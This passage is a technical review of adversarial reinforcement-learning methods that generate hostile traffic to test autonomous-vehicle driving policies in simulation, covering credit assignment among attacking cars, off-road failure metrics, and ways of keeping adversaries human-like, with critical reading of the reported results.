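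Distance is a crude measure of an adversary's responsibility for a crash. An adversary that brakes far ahead and starts a chain of reactions may deserve most of the credit, but it receives little reward. Wachi suggests headway or time to collision as alternatives.

### Two memories and a shared critic

Like many reinforcement learning methods, FailMaker stores past experience and trains on random samples from it. Non-hostile cars made the ego fail in only 3.4% of the one-car driving runs, so if such cars filled a single memory, it would hold about 28 runs without a failure for every run with one. FailMaker keeps separate memories for runs the ego survived and runs it failed, and the researcher sets the share of samples drawn from each. In the simpler experiment, Wachi drew equally from both for the first 2,500 episodes and then took three quarters of the samples from failures.

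The adversaries learn with MADDPG, an algorithm for training several agents together. Each adversary chooses its actions from its own observations, but during training a second network, called the critic, estimates the adversary's future reward from the observations and actions of every vehicle, including the ego. Accounting for the other vehicles' actions makes learning more stable.

### What the two experiments found

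The first experiment used a simple two-dimensional world in which the ego heads for a goal and backs away from any agent that comes too close. The ego fails if it touches another agent or a wall. The adversaries have their own goals and lose personal reward if they arrive late or collide. Wachi tested one adversary and then three.

The second experiment used AirSim, a 3D driving simulator, with one or two adversaries on a two-lane, one-way coastal road. All the cars followed the same path, which a person had driven beforehand, and observed the true state of the scene. The ego steered back towards the path whenever it drifted and kept its distance from the nearest adversary.

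Wachi also tested versions without some of the techniques. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test runs in which the ego failed.

| Training method | Simple world, 1 adversary | Simple world, 3 adversaries | Driving, 1 adversary | Driving, 2 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 2.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.9 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Both rewards | 8.6 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
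| Both, with separate memories | 11.4 | 23.0 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Both, with reward spread over time | 60.8 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 56.7 |
| Both, with spreading and contributor search | 79.6 | 82.9 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Full FailMaker | 95.6 | 99.2 | 78.1 | 84.5 |

Adversaries trained on the adversarial reward alone nearly always made the ego fail, but they also failed in at least 98% of runs. With the full method, each adversary failed in 1.0% to 1.4% of runs in the simple world and 2.8% to 3.4% in the driving simulator, close to the rates for non-hostile cars. Wachi uses the adversaries' failure rates to measure how natural the attacks are, although a car can avoid crashing and still drive strangely.

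A personal reward alone stopped the adversaries from crashing, but they hardly attacked at all. Spreading the reward over time made the largest difference, raising the ego's failure rate from 5.4% to 42.3% with one adversary on the road. Separate memories did little alone, but adding them to the other two techniques raised the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points in the same test.

The contributor search is harder to judge. It raised the failure rate by 23 points in driving with one adversary, where there was no credit to divide, but by only 12.5 points with two, where it should matter more. In a repeatable simulator, re-running a failure with the only adversary would normally reproduce it. With one adversary, the search may have helped by filtering out failures caused by the random actions that adversaries try during training, or the two training runs may have differed by chance. Wachi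 gives a single figure for each method and no spread across training runs.

The driving figures also combine accidents with very late arrivals, so the 78.1% is not a crash rate.

### What the re-runs assume

FailMaker trains against a fixed, rule-based ego, although Wachi notes that some of its techniques would also work against a learned one. Training the critic requires the ego's observations and actions, which an outside tester may not have. Wachi doesn't consider this requirement restrictive, because he expects developers to use the method while writing the ego's rules.

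The contributor search also needs a repeatable simulator. Wachi fixes the simulation's random seed so that removing a car should be the only change between runs. However, *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that CARLA produced significantly different results in repeated tests with the same starting conditions and sequence of events.

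The search resembles delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing test and re-runs it to find which parts are necessary for the failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) explains why a single re-run can mislead when results vary. If the failure disappears, the removed part may have been necessary, or the simulator may have behaved differently by chance. The paper cites work on autonomous-driving tests by Amini and colleagues, who found "soft" flakiness, the milder kind of inconsistency, in 4% to 68% of generated tests. "Hard" flakiness reached 74% in some configurations.

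Such variation could make FailMaker reward the wrong car. If one adversary alone can make the ego fail but does so in only 70% of re-runs, a single re-run will miss this 30% of the time. Repeating each of 55 re-runs 20 times would help, but it would take 1,100 simulations after one failed episode. Valle and colleagues reduce this computation by trying removals quickly and repeating runs only when they need statistical confirmation. They tested their methods on lifts and robots, not on cars. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which suggests that removing irrelevant cars might also make a crash easier to reproduce.

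### One agent in control of three cars

Chen and colleagues avoid dividing the credit by treating the three cars around the ego as one agent. The leader drives in the ego's current lane, ahead of it. The other two drive in the lane the ego is trying to enter, with the target vehicle at the front of the gap and the follow vehicle at the back. A single network takes the whole scene as input and chooses the throttle or brake for all three cars, none of which can steer. The cars share one reward, so the algorithm only has to find combinations of actions that earn it.

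This simplification assumes that the cars coordinate perfectly. Chen and colleagues justify the assumption by citing communication systems that link vehicles and roadside equipment. Ordinary drivers do not coordinate like this, so a trap that depends on precise timing between three cars may be very rare on real roads. The joint action also grows with each added car, and the shared reward does not show which car contributed to the crash.

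The attacks were effective even with the traffic-rule penalty that keeps the shared reward from being zero-sum. The rule-based ego completed only 7.1% of its lane changes, and the learned ego crashed in 90.6% of runs.

One strong attack reveals only one weakness, so Chen and colleagues trained 100 adversarial agents against each ego, each starting from a different random network. The team wanted the agents to settle on different attacks, so they left out the random exploration that normally helps an algorithm move past a good solution to a better one. They stopped training an agent when it had settled on an attack or its reward had reached a set level.

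They then grouped the attacks into risk patterns. They compared how often each attack produced different combinations of distances, speeds and ego positions, because comparing the networks directly would have been impractical. They measured the differences with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The clustering algorithm, DP-means, places each attack in the nearest group, or starts a new group if the distance to the nearest one exceeds a threshold.

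The number of groups can therefore vary with the data. However, Chen and colleagues set the threshold using a rough guess at how many groups they wanted, so the result partly depends on that guess.

In most patterns against the rule-based ego, the leader and the target vehicle blocked the way while the follow vehicle closed the gap. The learned ego sometimes drove into the leader or the target vehicle, and sometimes stopped even though it had room to move over. Chen and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to situations the learned ego had never encountered in training. These patterns show a developer what to fix more clearly than the crash rate does, even though the training never assigned credit to individual cars.

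### Supporting cars that narrow the ego's options

Recent methods often give the cars different roles before the attack begins. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents ScenGE, in which a large language model first designs one main threat, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck. The model receives a description of a harmless scene, along with relevant traffic rules, driving-test questions and types of pre-crash situation. ScenGE then turns the model's description of the threat into a program that runs in CARLA.

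ScenGE next adds ten background vehicles and records their normal movements. It selects the four whose paths are most relevant to the ego and the main threat, and alters about 60% of each path around its most influential moment. The optimisation has three aims:

- bring the vehicle close to the ego, so that the ego has less room to manoeuvre;
- place it near the line between the ego and the main threat, so that it blocks the ego's view;
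- keep its movement smooth.

The objective as printed would reward the opposite of all three, because the algorithm maximises terms that the text clearly says it should reduce.

The supporting cars follow their altered paths as fixed scripts during the test, even when the ego reacts to them.

Liu and colleagues compared ScenGE with five earlier methods, testing 800 scenarios per method on three egos trained by reinforcement learning. They report that ScenGE found 31.96% more severe collision cases, but the figure measures how often collisions happen, not how violent they are. It is the percentage-point difference between ScenGE's collision rate of 82.0% and the earlier methods' average of 50.0%. ScenGE's lead over the best of them, ChatScene, was 6.9 points, since ChatScene reached 75.1%.

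Adding supporting cars raised the collision rate from 80.3% with two altered cars to 82.0% with four, but the rate fell to 78.1% with six. Liu and colleagues suspect that six cars interfere with each other and create obvious disorder, which makes the ego drive cautiously. Removing the term that brings cars close to the ego lowered the rate to 78.6%, and removing the term that blocks its view lowered it to 79.4%.

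A separate test on LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, compared the main threat with and without supporting cars. LMDrive's driving score fell from 87.7 in harmless traffic to 83.7 with the main threat alone and 80.4 when supporting cars were added. The reported variation was about 5 points in both hostile conditions, so the extra effect of the supporting cars is uncertain.

Liu and colleagues also recreated two scenarios with a real vehicle on a closed road, 15 times each. In 73.3% of runs of the first, the vehicle failed to react in time to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction. In 60% of runs of the second, it failed to change course for an accelerating scooter during a left turn. These tests show that the main threats can cause failures outside a simulator, but did not measure how much the supporting traffic contributed.

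*KG-ASG* separates the roles more strictly. A language model fine-tuned on 1,500 examples of collision reasoning chooses a type of collision, one primary attacker and up to two supporting vehicles. A supporting vehicle might block an escape route or put pressure on the ego from behind. A separate program then selects paths from 32 candidates. Only the primary attacker may touch the ego, so the program rejects any scenario in which a supporting vehicle hits it.

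In the first tests, the ego followed a predetermined path, so it could not brake or swerve to escape. *KG-ASG* caused the intended failure in 92.6% of these runs. A version without the language model, using the same number of cars, succeeded in 93.0%, but several cars hit the ego in 43.6% of its scenarios, compared with none for the full method.

The full method also rejects collisions by supporting vehicles, so this comparison does not isolate the language model's contribution. An intermediate version with the language model but without the strict collision limits succeeded in 92.8% of runs, but only 68.8% were valid attacks by the primary car alone. With the limits, the valid share rose to 92.2%.

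Success was much lower when the ego could react, ranging from 39.0% to 47.4% across three controllers. *KG-ASG* then adjusted failed attacks using the path the ego had just driven, with up to five retries. This raised success to between 51.8% and 55.4% with the controllers unchanged. This shows that *KG-ASG* can adapt an attack to a particular ego, though only between runs and not while the cars are moving.

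Limiting contact to one car makes it clear which car hit the ego, but not whether the crash would have happened without the supporting cars. Whether the ego was at fault is a separate question, which Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) answer in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* by blaming the ego only if a careful reference driver would have avoided the collision.

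### Measuring what each attacker adds

Srinivasan and colleagues trained a single adversary and left the allocation of rewards among several to future work. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) return to the idea of re-running a scene, but they change how a car behaves instead of removing it. Their world model is a network trained on recorded driving that generates the movements of surrounding vehicles. Each vehicle has a role label that sets whether it should attack or drive normally. Switching an attacker back to normal driving shows what its attack added, whereas removing the car would also open up space on the road.

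The ego's planner stays frozen while the attackers learn. Its performance is a score $U$, which rises with progress and falls with collisions and other safety failures. For a group of attackers $A$, Nie and colleagues calculate attacker $i$'s own contribution as

$$\Delta_i = U(A \setminus \{i\}) - U(A)$$

Here $A \setminus \{i\}$ means the same scene with attacker $i$ driving normally. They also calculate a team contribution, which is the ego's score when every attacker drives normally minus its score when they all attack. Each attacker's reward is a weighted sum of its own contribution and the team's.

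Suppose the ego scores 10 in normal traffic, 7 when only car A attacks, 9 when only car B attacks and 1 when both do. A's own contribution is $9 - 1 = 8$, B's is $7 - 1 = 6$ and the team's is $10 - 1 = 9$. B lowers the score by only 1 when it attacks alone, but by 6 when it joins A. FailMaker records only whether the ego failed, so it cannot distinguish a partner that makes a large difference from one that makes just enough difference to cause the failure.

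The team term also matters when either car alone can reduce the ego's score to 0. If both attack, switching one back to normal driving doesn't change the score, so each car's individual contribution is zero even though the attack succeeded. The team contribution is still 10, so both cars receive a reward.

Nie and colleagues limit how many cars may attack. Their method first lets the surrounding vehicles drive normally and scores each one on its potential threat, how realistically it moves and whether it adds a different kind of risk. It then selects a primary attacker and the most promising partner. Another network predicts whether the partner would lower the ego's score further, and the partner joins only if the predicted probability is high enough. In the example where either car could do all the damage, a second attacker adds nothing, so with an accurate prediction the second car would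 keep driving normally.

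## Forcing the ego vehicle off the road

An off-road failure occurs when the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area, with or without contact. Supporting cars that block the ego's escape routes make a collision more likely, but if the only way out is over the kerb, the ego may leave the road without a collision. Few researchers have tried to cause off-road failures deliberately. The main experiment, on a simulated T-junction, produced very high off-road rates, but it is unclear whether the adversary's reward depended on what the ego did.

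### How to tell that a car has left the road

Researchers can test for an off-road failure in several ways. They can count one when:

- the centre of the car is outside the drivable area;
- at least one of its corners is outside;
- the car is further from a reference route than a set limit.

The corner test is stricter than the centre test. If a car of length $L$ and width $W$ heads for the edge of a straight road at an angle $\theta$, its leading corner is closer to the edge than its centre by

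$$\frac{L}{2}\sin\theta + \frac{W}{2}\cos\theta$$

If a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide leaves the road at 30 degrees to the edge, the corner test registers a failure while the car's centre is still 1.9 metres inside the road. The centre test does not detect a car driving with two wheels on the footpath.

Measuring the distance from a route is simpler because it doesn't require a map of the road's edges, but the result depends heavily on the threshold. *ADV-0*, a 2026 method that chooses hostile manoeuvres using a model of recorded traffic, has a loose off-road threshold of 10 metres. If the route follows the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car can be more than 8 metres outside its lane before it exceeds that threshold. At that distance, it might be well off a narrow street but still on the road at a wide junction.

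Simulators also differ in whether leaving the road ends the run. The documentation for the driving simulator MetaDrive, *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, lists driving out of the road as an event that ends the run. In another simulator, highway-env, the default settings for the intersection task let the run continue. Researchers can report the share of runs with a departure in either case. If the run continues, they can also report the share of time spent off the road, and one early mistake may then count for hundreds of steps.

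The terminology also varies. *Beyond Safety Filtering* (2026), which trains connected cars to cross a junction, calls contact with the road's boundary a "vehicle-road collision" and subtracts one point for it in evaluation, the same as for hitting another car. A collision rate from such a paper may therefore include what other researchers would call off-road failures.

### Leaving the road without contact

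An adversary can force the ego vehicle off the road by occupying the space it needs. In Huang and colleagues' highway-merging task, the ego vehicle starts on a ramp and has to enter the main road before the ramp ends. The adversary controls the acceleration of another car, which must stay in the middle lane. In the zero-sum version of the game, Huang and colleagues found that the adversary learned to block the lane before the ego vehicle could enter it, and the ego vehicle then ran into the end of the ramp.

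An adversary can also threaten a collision that the ego avoids by swerving off the road. A learned ego has a reason to swerve if its reward function penalizes leaving the road much less than hitting a car, but it gains nothing by swerving if the two penalties are equal. A human driver might also sensibly leave the road when a car approaches head-on.

An ego vehicle that steers using camera images can also fail because it sees another car in an unfamiliar position. The image is genuine, but the ego's network has not learned to steer in such a scene. The other car may be some distance away and pose no real threat.

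Ordinary training methods often overlook some of the reasons a car leaves its path. *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) ends a run when this happens and assumes that the only cause is a poor choice of steering angle. With an adversary in the scene, the ego vehicle may have steered reasonably in response to another car, or it may have left its path because it accelerated too early.

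### MAD-ARL at a T-junction

Sharif and Marijan's 2021 paper on the robustness of multi-agent driving, originally titled *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Policies*, reports the most direct experiment. Their framework, MAD-ARL, places two ego vehicles and one adversary near a T-junction in the CARLA simulator. The egos are supposed to cross the junction and the adversary to turn left. Each trip's start and end points are 27 to 44 metres apart.

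Each car has a front camera that produces a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. A neural network uses the image to choose one of nine combinations of steering, throttle and brake. The cars do not communicate. Sharif and Marijan trained the two egos for 610 episodes without an adversary, then froze them and trained the adversary against one of them for 101 episodes. They tested the adversary against both egos.

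The ego's reward at each step is

$$R_{ego} = (D_{t-1} - D_t) + \frac{F_t}{10} - 100\,(CV_t + CO_t) - 0.5\,(IO_t + IOL_t) + \beta$$

$F_t$ is the car's forward speed. $CV_t$ equals 1 if the car collides with a vehicle, and $CO_t$ equals 1 if it collides with another object. $IO_t$ equals 1 if the car is off the road at the junction, and $IOL_t$ equals 1 if it is outside its lane. $\beta$ is a constant meant to encourage driving in the correct lane. Sharif and Marijan define $D$ as the distance covered, but the first term rewards progress only if $D$ is the distance still to go.

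With these weights, the off-road penalty does little to discourage the ego from swerving off the road to avoid a crash. The penalty is 100 for a collision and at most 1 for each step off the road. Because the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted off-road penalty would total no more than 100 even if the ego stayed off the road forever. Lost progress would also reduce the ego's return.

Sharif and Marijan compared two rewards for the adversary:

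$$R_{collision} = (D_{t-1} - D_t) + \frac{F_t}{10} + 5\,(CV_t + CO_t) + 0.05\,(IO_t + IOL_t)$$

$$R_{offroad} = (D_{t-1} - D_t) + \frac{F_t}{10} + 0.05\,(IO_t + IOL_t)$$

The adversaries differ only in whether they are rewarded for collisions. The researchers expected the adversary without this reward to be more effective. They then ran 50 test episodes of 2,000 steps for each car; an earlier version of the paper used five. The table shows the ego vehicles' off-road error rates, where 0 means no error and values near 1 mean almost constant failure.

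| Test condition | First ego | Second ego |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Adversary with the collision reward | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Adversary with the off-road reward | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The off-road adversary also caused more collisions, and caused them sooner, than the one rewarded for collisions. Without an adversary, the egos never hit each other, although they sometimes hit footpaths. With either adversary, they hit both the adversary and each other. In one illustrated run, the first ego leaves the road without crossing the junction. In another, the second ego collides with the adversary and then leaves the road, so the failures include departures that follow a crash.

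The error rate measures departures from the correct lane, so it does not show how often the ego vehicles left the drivable area. Drifting into the next lane would count as an error even if the car stayed on the road.

Sharif and Marijan then retrained the egos for 306 episodes with each adversary. Retraining with the off-road adversary reduced off-road errors and collisions with cars and objects. Retraining with the collision adversary helped much less, and the second ego still hit roadside objects. Sharif and Marijan suggest that the off-road adversary kept enough distance for the egos to learn to cross safely, whereas crashes with the collision adversary slowed them down and left them less opportunity to improve their steering.

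The results for time before the first collision are less consistent. It increased for both egos after retraining with the collision adversary, but for only one after retraining with the off-road adversary. Sharif and Marijan still prefer the off-road adversary because the overall collision rate fell and the egos could recover after a first crash.

Retraining also gave the egos about 45% more training steps than their original training. Sharif and Marijan did not retrain a comparison pair for the same time with a harmless third car, so the extra training may explain some of the improvement. The tests took place at the same junction with an adversary present, so they provide little evidence of how the egos would perform in other traffic.

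### Whose off-road driving earns the reward?

The equations do not specify whether $IO_t$ and $IOL_t$ in the adversary's reward refer to the egos or to the adversary itself, so the adversary could be learning either to force the egos off the road or to drive off the road itself.

Most of the evidence in the MAD-ARL paper suggests that the car leaving the road is the adversary. Sharif and Marijan write that it learns to steer off the road for most of its crossing, and that this unusual behaviour acts as noise in what the egos see. They describe its attack as only off-road steering. In the ego's reward, the same symbols refer to that ego's own driving. Palanisamy (2019), in *Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the software underneath MAD-ARL has a separate reward for each car. This is compatible with the same reading but is weak evidence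 for it, because a separate reward could still depend on what another car does.

The wording of a companion paper suggests instead that the reward is based on the egos' failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Adversarial Policies*, Sharif and Marijan (2021) use nearly the same collision term and say that it rewards collisions and off-road errors "in ACs", meaning the autonomous cars under test. Both papers also call the contest zero-sum, which would fit this reading. But neither adversary's reward is the negative of an ego's reward. A collision lowers the ego's reward by 100 and raises the collision adversary's by 5, and the adversary also earns reward for its own speed and progress.

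The first reading seems more likely. Every term in $R_{offroad}$ would then depend on the adversary's own driving, so the adversary would get no reward for disturbing an ego. It would be a fast, careless driver whose behaviour happened to confuse the egos. Even the reward for going off-road would be small compared with the reward for speed. If speed is in metres per second, driving at 10 metres per second gives a reward of 1 per step, while the two off-road terms together give at most 0.1.

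The same calculation may explain why the collision reward did so badly. At 5 metres per second, the adversary receives 0.5 per step for speed alone, so ten steps of driving give it as much reward as one collision. If a collision ends the run, the adversary loses more reward by crashing early than it gains. Under the first reading, it would also receive the same 5 for hitting a lamp post as for hitting an ego vehicle. The collision adversary's average reward fluctuated throughout training, while the off-road adversary's settled about halfway through.

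A useful control would be a third adversary with the same rewards for speed and progress but no off-road term. If it disturbed the ego vehicles just as much, the off-road reward would be irrelevant. A car that chose its actions at random would be another useful control, as it was in the highway tests by Doreste and colleagues.

### Seven more adversaries and an empty road

In the companion paper, Sharif and Marijan trained adversaries with seven standard reinforcement learning algorithms. They used them to attack the two egos that had driven best in earlier tests. These egos, A3C and TD3, are also named after their training algorithms. Training took place at a four-way junction, and the tests also included a T-junction the cars had not encountered before. The table shows the egos' off-road error rates, averaged over 50 episodes.

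| Ego | Adversary's algorithm | Four-way junction | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | PPO | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| A3C | A2C | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| A3C | A3C | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| A3C | IMPALA | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| A3C | DQN | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| TD3 | DDPG | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| TD3 | TD3 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

In some of these results, the ego vehicle failed without a collision. At the T-junction, the A3C ego had no collisions with cars or objects when it faced the PPO or A2C adversary, but its off-road error rates were 0.31 and 0.21, respectively. As in MAD-ARL, an off-road error could mean that the ego had left its lane but not the drivable area.

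It is harder to show that the adversaries caused these errors. At the four-way junction, neither ego made off-road errors in ordinary traffic, so all seven adversaries appear to have had some effect there. At the T-junction, the A3C ego had an off-road error rate of 0.12 even in ordinary traffic. Its rate was almost the same with the DQN adversary and lower with the A3C adversary. The ordinary traffic also contained a different mix of cars, so even the larger differences may not be due to hostile driving.

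The strongest reason for caution is that the A3C ego had an off-road error rate of 0.98 at the T-junction with no other cars present, far higher than against any adversary. It had trained in traffic, and removing the traffic was enough to make it fail. A camera-driven ego this sensitive to its surroundings may leave its lane whenever the scene changes, even when no other car is attacking it.

Off-road rates can also mislead when a car stops. In the companion paper's ordinary tests, the A2C and IMPALA egos had no off-road errors because they stood still. An ego that leaves its lane and then stops, however, may add to its error rate for the rest of the run. Against the DDPG adversary at the T-junction, the TD3 ego barely moved for most of the episode, so its rate of 0.80 could reflect a brief mistake followed by a long wait. For this reason, Sharif and Marijan recommend reading the error rates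 together with the car's speed.

MAD-ARL has a similar problem with time. The egos' training episodes averaged about 490 steps, but test episodes lasted up to 2,000. Sharif and Marijan attribute the errors that the egos made without an adversary to this difference. They also stopped runs early after a collision with the collision adversary, and say that this reduced the number of detected impacts with roadside objects. Early stopping may also have ended some runs before an ego would have left the road. The gap between 0.16 and 0.91 for the first ego is probably too large for early stopping alone to explain, but the two adversaries did not have equal opportunities to cause off-road errors.

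### Did earlier adversaries try to expel the ego?

Neither Wachi nor Huang and colleagues define the adversary's aim as forcing the ego vehicle off the road, although Zhang and colleagues label both works that way.

Wachi does not specifically reward the adversary for making the ego leave its path, but the ego's rules could still lead to an off-road failure. Because the ego tries to keep its distance, an adversary could approach from one side and make it move towards the other. The ego may have hit the rock in Wachi's illustrated example this way, although he does not describe its route. In his simpler experiment, touching the boundary wall counts as a failure, which is closer to a rule about the drivable area.

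In one of the results in Huang and colleagues' paper, the ego vehicle runs out of road when the adversary blocks its merge. The adversary's goal is to lower the ego's total reward rather than to force it off the road, but blocking the lane is an effective way to do that. Huang and colleagues present this result as a fault of the zero-sum game. In their own version, the adversary left the task solvable, and the ego learned to enter the middle lane and then move straight to the leftmost one.

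The version of Sharif and Marijan's companion paper that Zhang and colleagues cite fits the off-road label better, because its reward explicitly includes off-road driving. Zhang and colleagues label it as a collision attack, which is correct but incomplete. A stricter classification would separate the failure an adversary is rewarded for causing from the failures that appear in the results.

### Why collision is the more common aim

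The ego's controls sometimes rule out off-road failures. In the default version of highway-env's intersection task, the ego can only choose a target speed of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second. It cannot choose to steer, so an adversary cannot make it swerve off the road. Chen and colleagues' hostile cars could not steer either, which limited how they could push the ego sideways.

A zero-sum reward also tends to favour collisions. If the ego in MAD-ARL faced a truly zero-sum adversary, the adversary would receive 100 for a collision and at most 1 for each step the ego spent off the road. It would have little reason to force the ego off the road unless a crash was difficult to cause. If the environment penalized both events equally, the adversary would have more reason to cause whichever was easier.

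Collisions are also easier to define. A simulator only has to check whether two vehicles overlap, but an off-road test needs the road's edges or a distance limit. A collision between the adversary and the ego also shows that the adversary was involved, even if it doesn't establish fault. When the ego drives off the road alone, a tester has to re-run the scene, as Wachi and Nie et al. do, to find out whether the adversary made a difference. This check is needed because an ego can fail without an adversary, as the A3C ego did on an empty road.

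Looking only for collisions can miss other failures, such as the stalling and departures from the reference path that *ADV-0* found. An ego that stops whenever a car comes near could avoid every collision and still be unable to complete its journey. Because of its 10-metre threshold, *ADV-0* may also miss shorter departures from the road, including some that would endanger a pedestrian on the footpath.

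Most recent methods instead use the drivable area to restrain the adversary. *Challenger*, a 2025 method for generating adversarial driving scenes, applies its drivable-area rule to the attacking car's path. The rule prevents the attacker from cutting across a footpath to reach the ego, but does not reward the attacker for forcing the ego onto one. It would also exclude the behaviour that Sharif and Marijan describe in MAD-ARL, where the adversary spends most of its crossing off the road.

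## Making the adversary drive like a plausible human

Chen and colleagues doubted the value of crashes in which the adversary simply rams the ego vehicle, because real drivers would seldom cause them. Other critics object that the ego would not be to blame. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, give the examples of a car that rams the ego from the side and one that changes lanes just in front of it. In both cases the ego may be unable to avoid contact. *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* adds that such tests can suggest weaknesses that aren't real, which may set back development.

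A personal reward like Wachi's makes the adversary protect itself, but it can still drive strangely. Researchers have tried to fix this more directly by limiting the adversary's actions, modeling the mistakes and habits of human drivers, or counting a crash only if the ego vehicle was at fault.

### Limiting speed and acceleration

*Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) criticised Behzadan and Munir's racing adversary for approaching the ego from behind at high speed. The ego could hardly avoid the collision, and on a real road the adversary would be at fault. Kuutti and colleagues put their own adversary in front of the ego on a straight highway and let it control only its acceleration, so the ego can crash only by running into the car ahead. They limited the adversary's acceleration to between −6 and 2 metres per second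 squared and tested four speed ranges.

The adversary's reward is

$$r_t = \min\left(\frac{1}{h_t},\,100\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the time headway, the gap between the cars divided by the ego's speed. A headway of 2 seconds earns 0.5 per step and a headway of 0.1 seconds earns 10, so the adversary learns to shrink the gap without a separate payment for contact.

Both egos were neural networks trained to follow at a headway of 2 seconds, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. Neither crashed in ten hours of simulated tests with hand-designed manoeuvres, and the imitation ego looked safer because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 for the other. Against the adversary, the imitation ego did worse. The table shows the average number of collisions in a training run of 2,500 episodes.

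| Adversary's speed (metres per second) | Imitation ego | Reinforcement learning ego |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | 486.6 | 0 |
| 12 to 30 | 799.6 | 0 |
| 17 to 35 | 315.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 to 35 | 644.0 | 2.0 |

Over five runs of each combination, Kuutti and colleagues found 11,243 collisions, all but 16 of them with the imitation ego. Because they counted collisions while the adversary was still learning, the totals also depend on how quickly it learned. A higher top speed led to fewer collisions with the imitation ego, possibly because the adversary had more options to explore and so learned more slowly.

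In one successful attack, the adversary repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the ego was accelerating hard to close the gap, then braked as hard as the limit allowed. This exposed a fixable flaw in the imitation ego, which kept accelerating whenever its headway was above 2 seconds, even if the car ahead was slowing and the difference in speed was large.

Limits like these keep each action within a normal car's abilities, but the whole sequence can still be implausible. Few people accelerate and brake over and over on an open highway. On a slippery road, some actions within the limits may also be physically impossible. Kuutti and colleagues varied the road's friction coefficient down to 0.4, at which tyres can provide only about 3.9 metres per second squared of braking. An adversary could brake harder than that without exceeding its limit, unless the simulator also applied the lower grip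 to it.

### Modelling a driver who misjudges the risk

The 2023 work on human risk cognition gives the adversary a reason to crash that a person might have. The ego changes lanes in front of a faster adversary, whose reward is

$$r_t = 0.5\,\frac{v_t}{v_{max}} + 0.5\,c_t$$

where $v_t$ is its speed, and $c_t$ is −1 if it collides and 1 if it does not. It gains nothing from hitting the ego. It wants to drive fast and stay safe, and it crashes because it underestimates the danger.

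The misjudgement comes from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people make decisions under risk. The theory replaces a probability $p$ with a distorted weight:

$$\omega(p) = \frac{p^{\eta}}{\left(p^{\eta} + (1-p)^{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}}$$

At $\eta = 1$ there is no distortion, and smaller values make a likely event seem less likely. If the true probability of a collision is 90%, the weight is about 87% at $\eta = 0.9$ but only 0.3% at $\eta = 0.1$. In one test, the adversary started 30 metres behind the ego, travelling 5 metres per second faster. It hit the ego at $\eta = 0.1$ and avoided it at $\eta = 0.9$.

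The lower setting represents an extreme misjudgement of probability, and the researchers chose it without fitting it to the behaviour of real drivers. At that setting, the formula oddly gives a 10% chance slightly more weight than a 50% chance. The researchers' argument that training will be stable assumes that the weight always rises with the probability, and they show learning curves only for $\eta = 0.9$.

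To grade the collisions, *Adversarial Driving Behavior Generation Incorporating Human Risk Cognition for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* divides the starting conditions into three zones:

- **Hesitant.** The adversary starts close behind the ego and much faster. It could get past before the ego moves over, so it crashes only if it slows down too cautiously.
- **Crazy.** The adversary starts far back with little extra speed, so it has to accelerate aggressively to reach the ego.
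- **Reasonable.** In all other conditions, a driving error or an underestimated risk could plausibly cause the crash.

The researchers tested each adversary from the same 1,600 starting conditions. The conservative adversary in the table had a similar reward for speed and safety but judged probabilities correctly. The hostile one received a reward of 1 for a collision and −1 otherwise.

| Adversary | Collision rate, hesitant zone | Collision rate, reasonable zone | Collision rate, crazy zone | Total collisions |
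|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 56.7% | 2.3% | 0% | 168 |
| Hostile | 100% | 100% | 76.7% | 1,392 |
| Misjudging, $\eta = 0.1$ | 2.7% | 68.6% | 2.5% | 323 |
| Misjudging, $\eta = 0.9$ | 11.9% | 31.3% | 0% | 167 |

These rates imply that about 428 of the starting conditions were in the reasonable zone. The hostile adversary caused a crash in all of them, and the adversary with $\eta = 0.1$ in about 294. The reasonable zone accounted for 91% of the collisions caused by the $\eta = 0.1$ adversary, but only 31% of those caused by the hostile one. By modelling human error, a tester would avoid sorting through hundreds of contrived crashes, but would also miss about a third of the reasonable starting conditions in which the ego could be hit.

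The zones describe only the cars' starting positions and speeds, so a crash still counts as reasonable if the adversary starts in the reasonable zone and then deliberately rams the ego. The researchers also drew the zone boundaries by judgement and say these would change from case to case.

Misjudged probability is only one kind of human error. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025) traces driving style to lasting traits such as aggressiveness and to temporary states such as fatigue or distraction. A distracted driver may not see the other car at all. The adversary in the lane-change test can't make that mistake because it always knows where the ego is.

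### Rewarding the adversary for human-like driving

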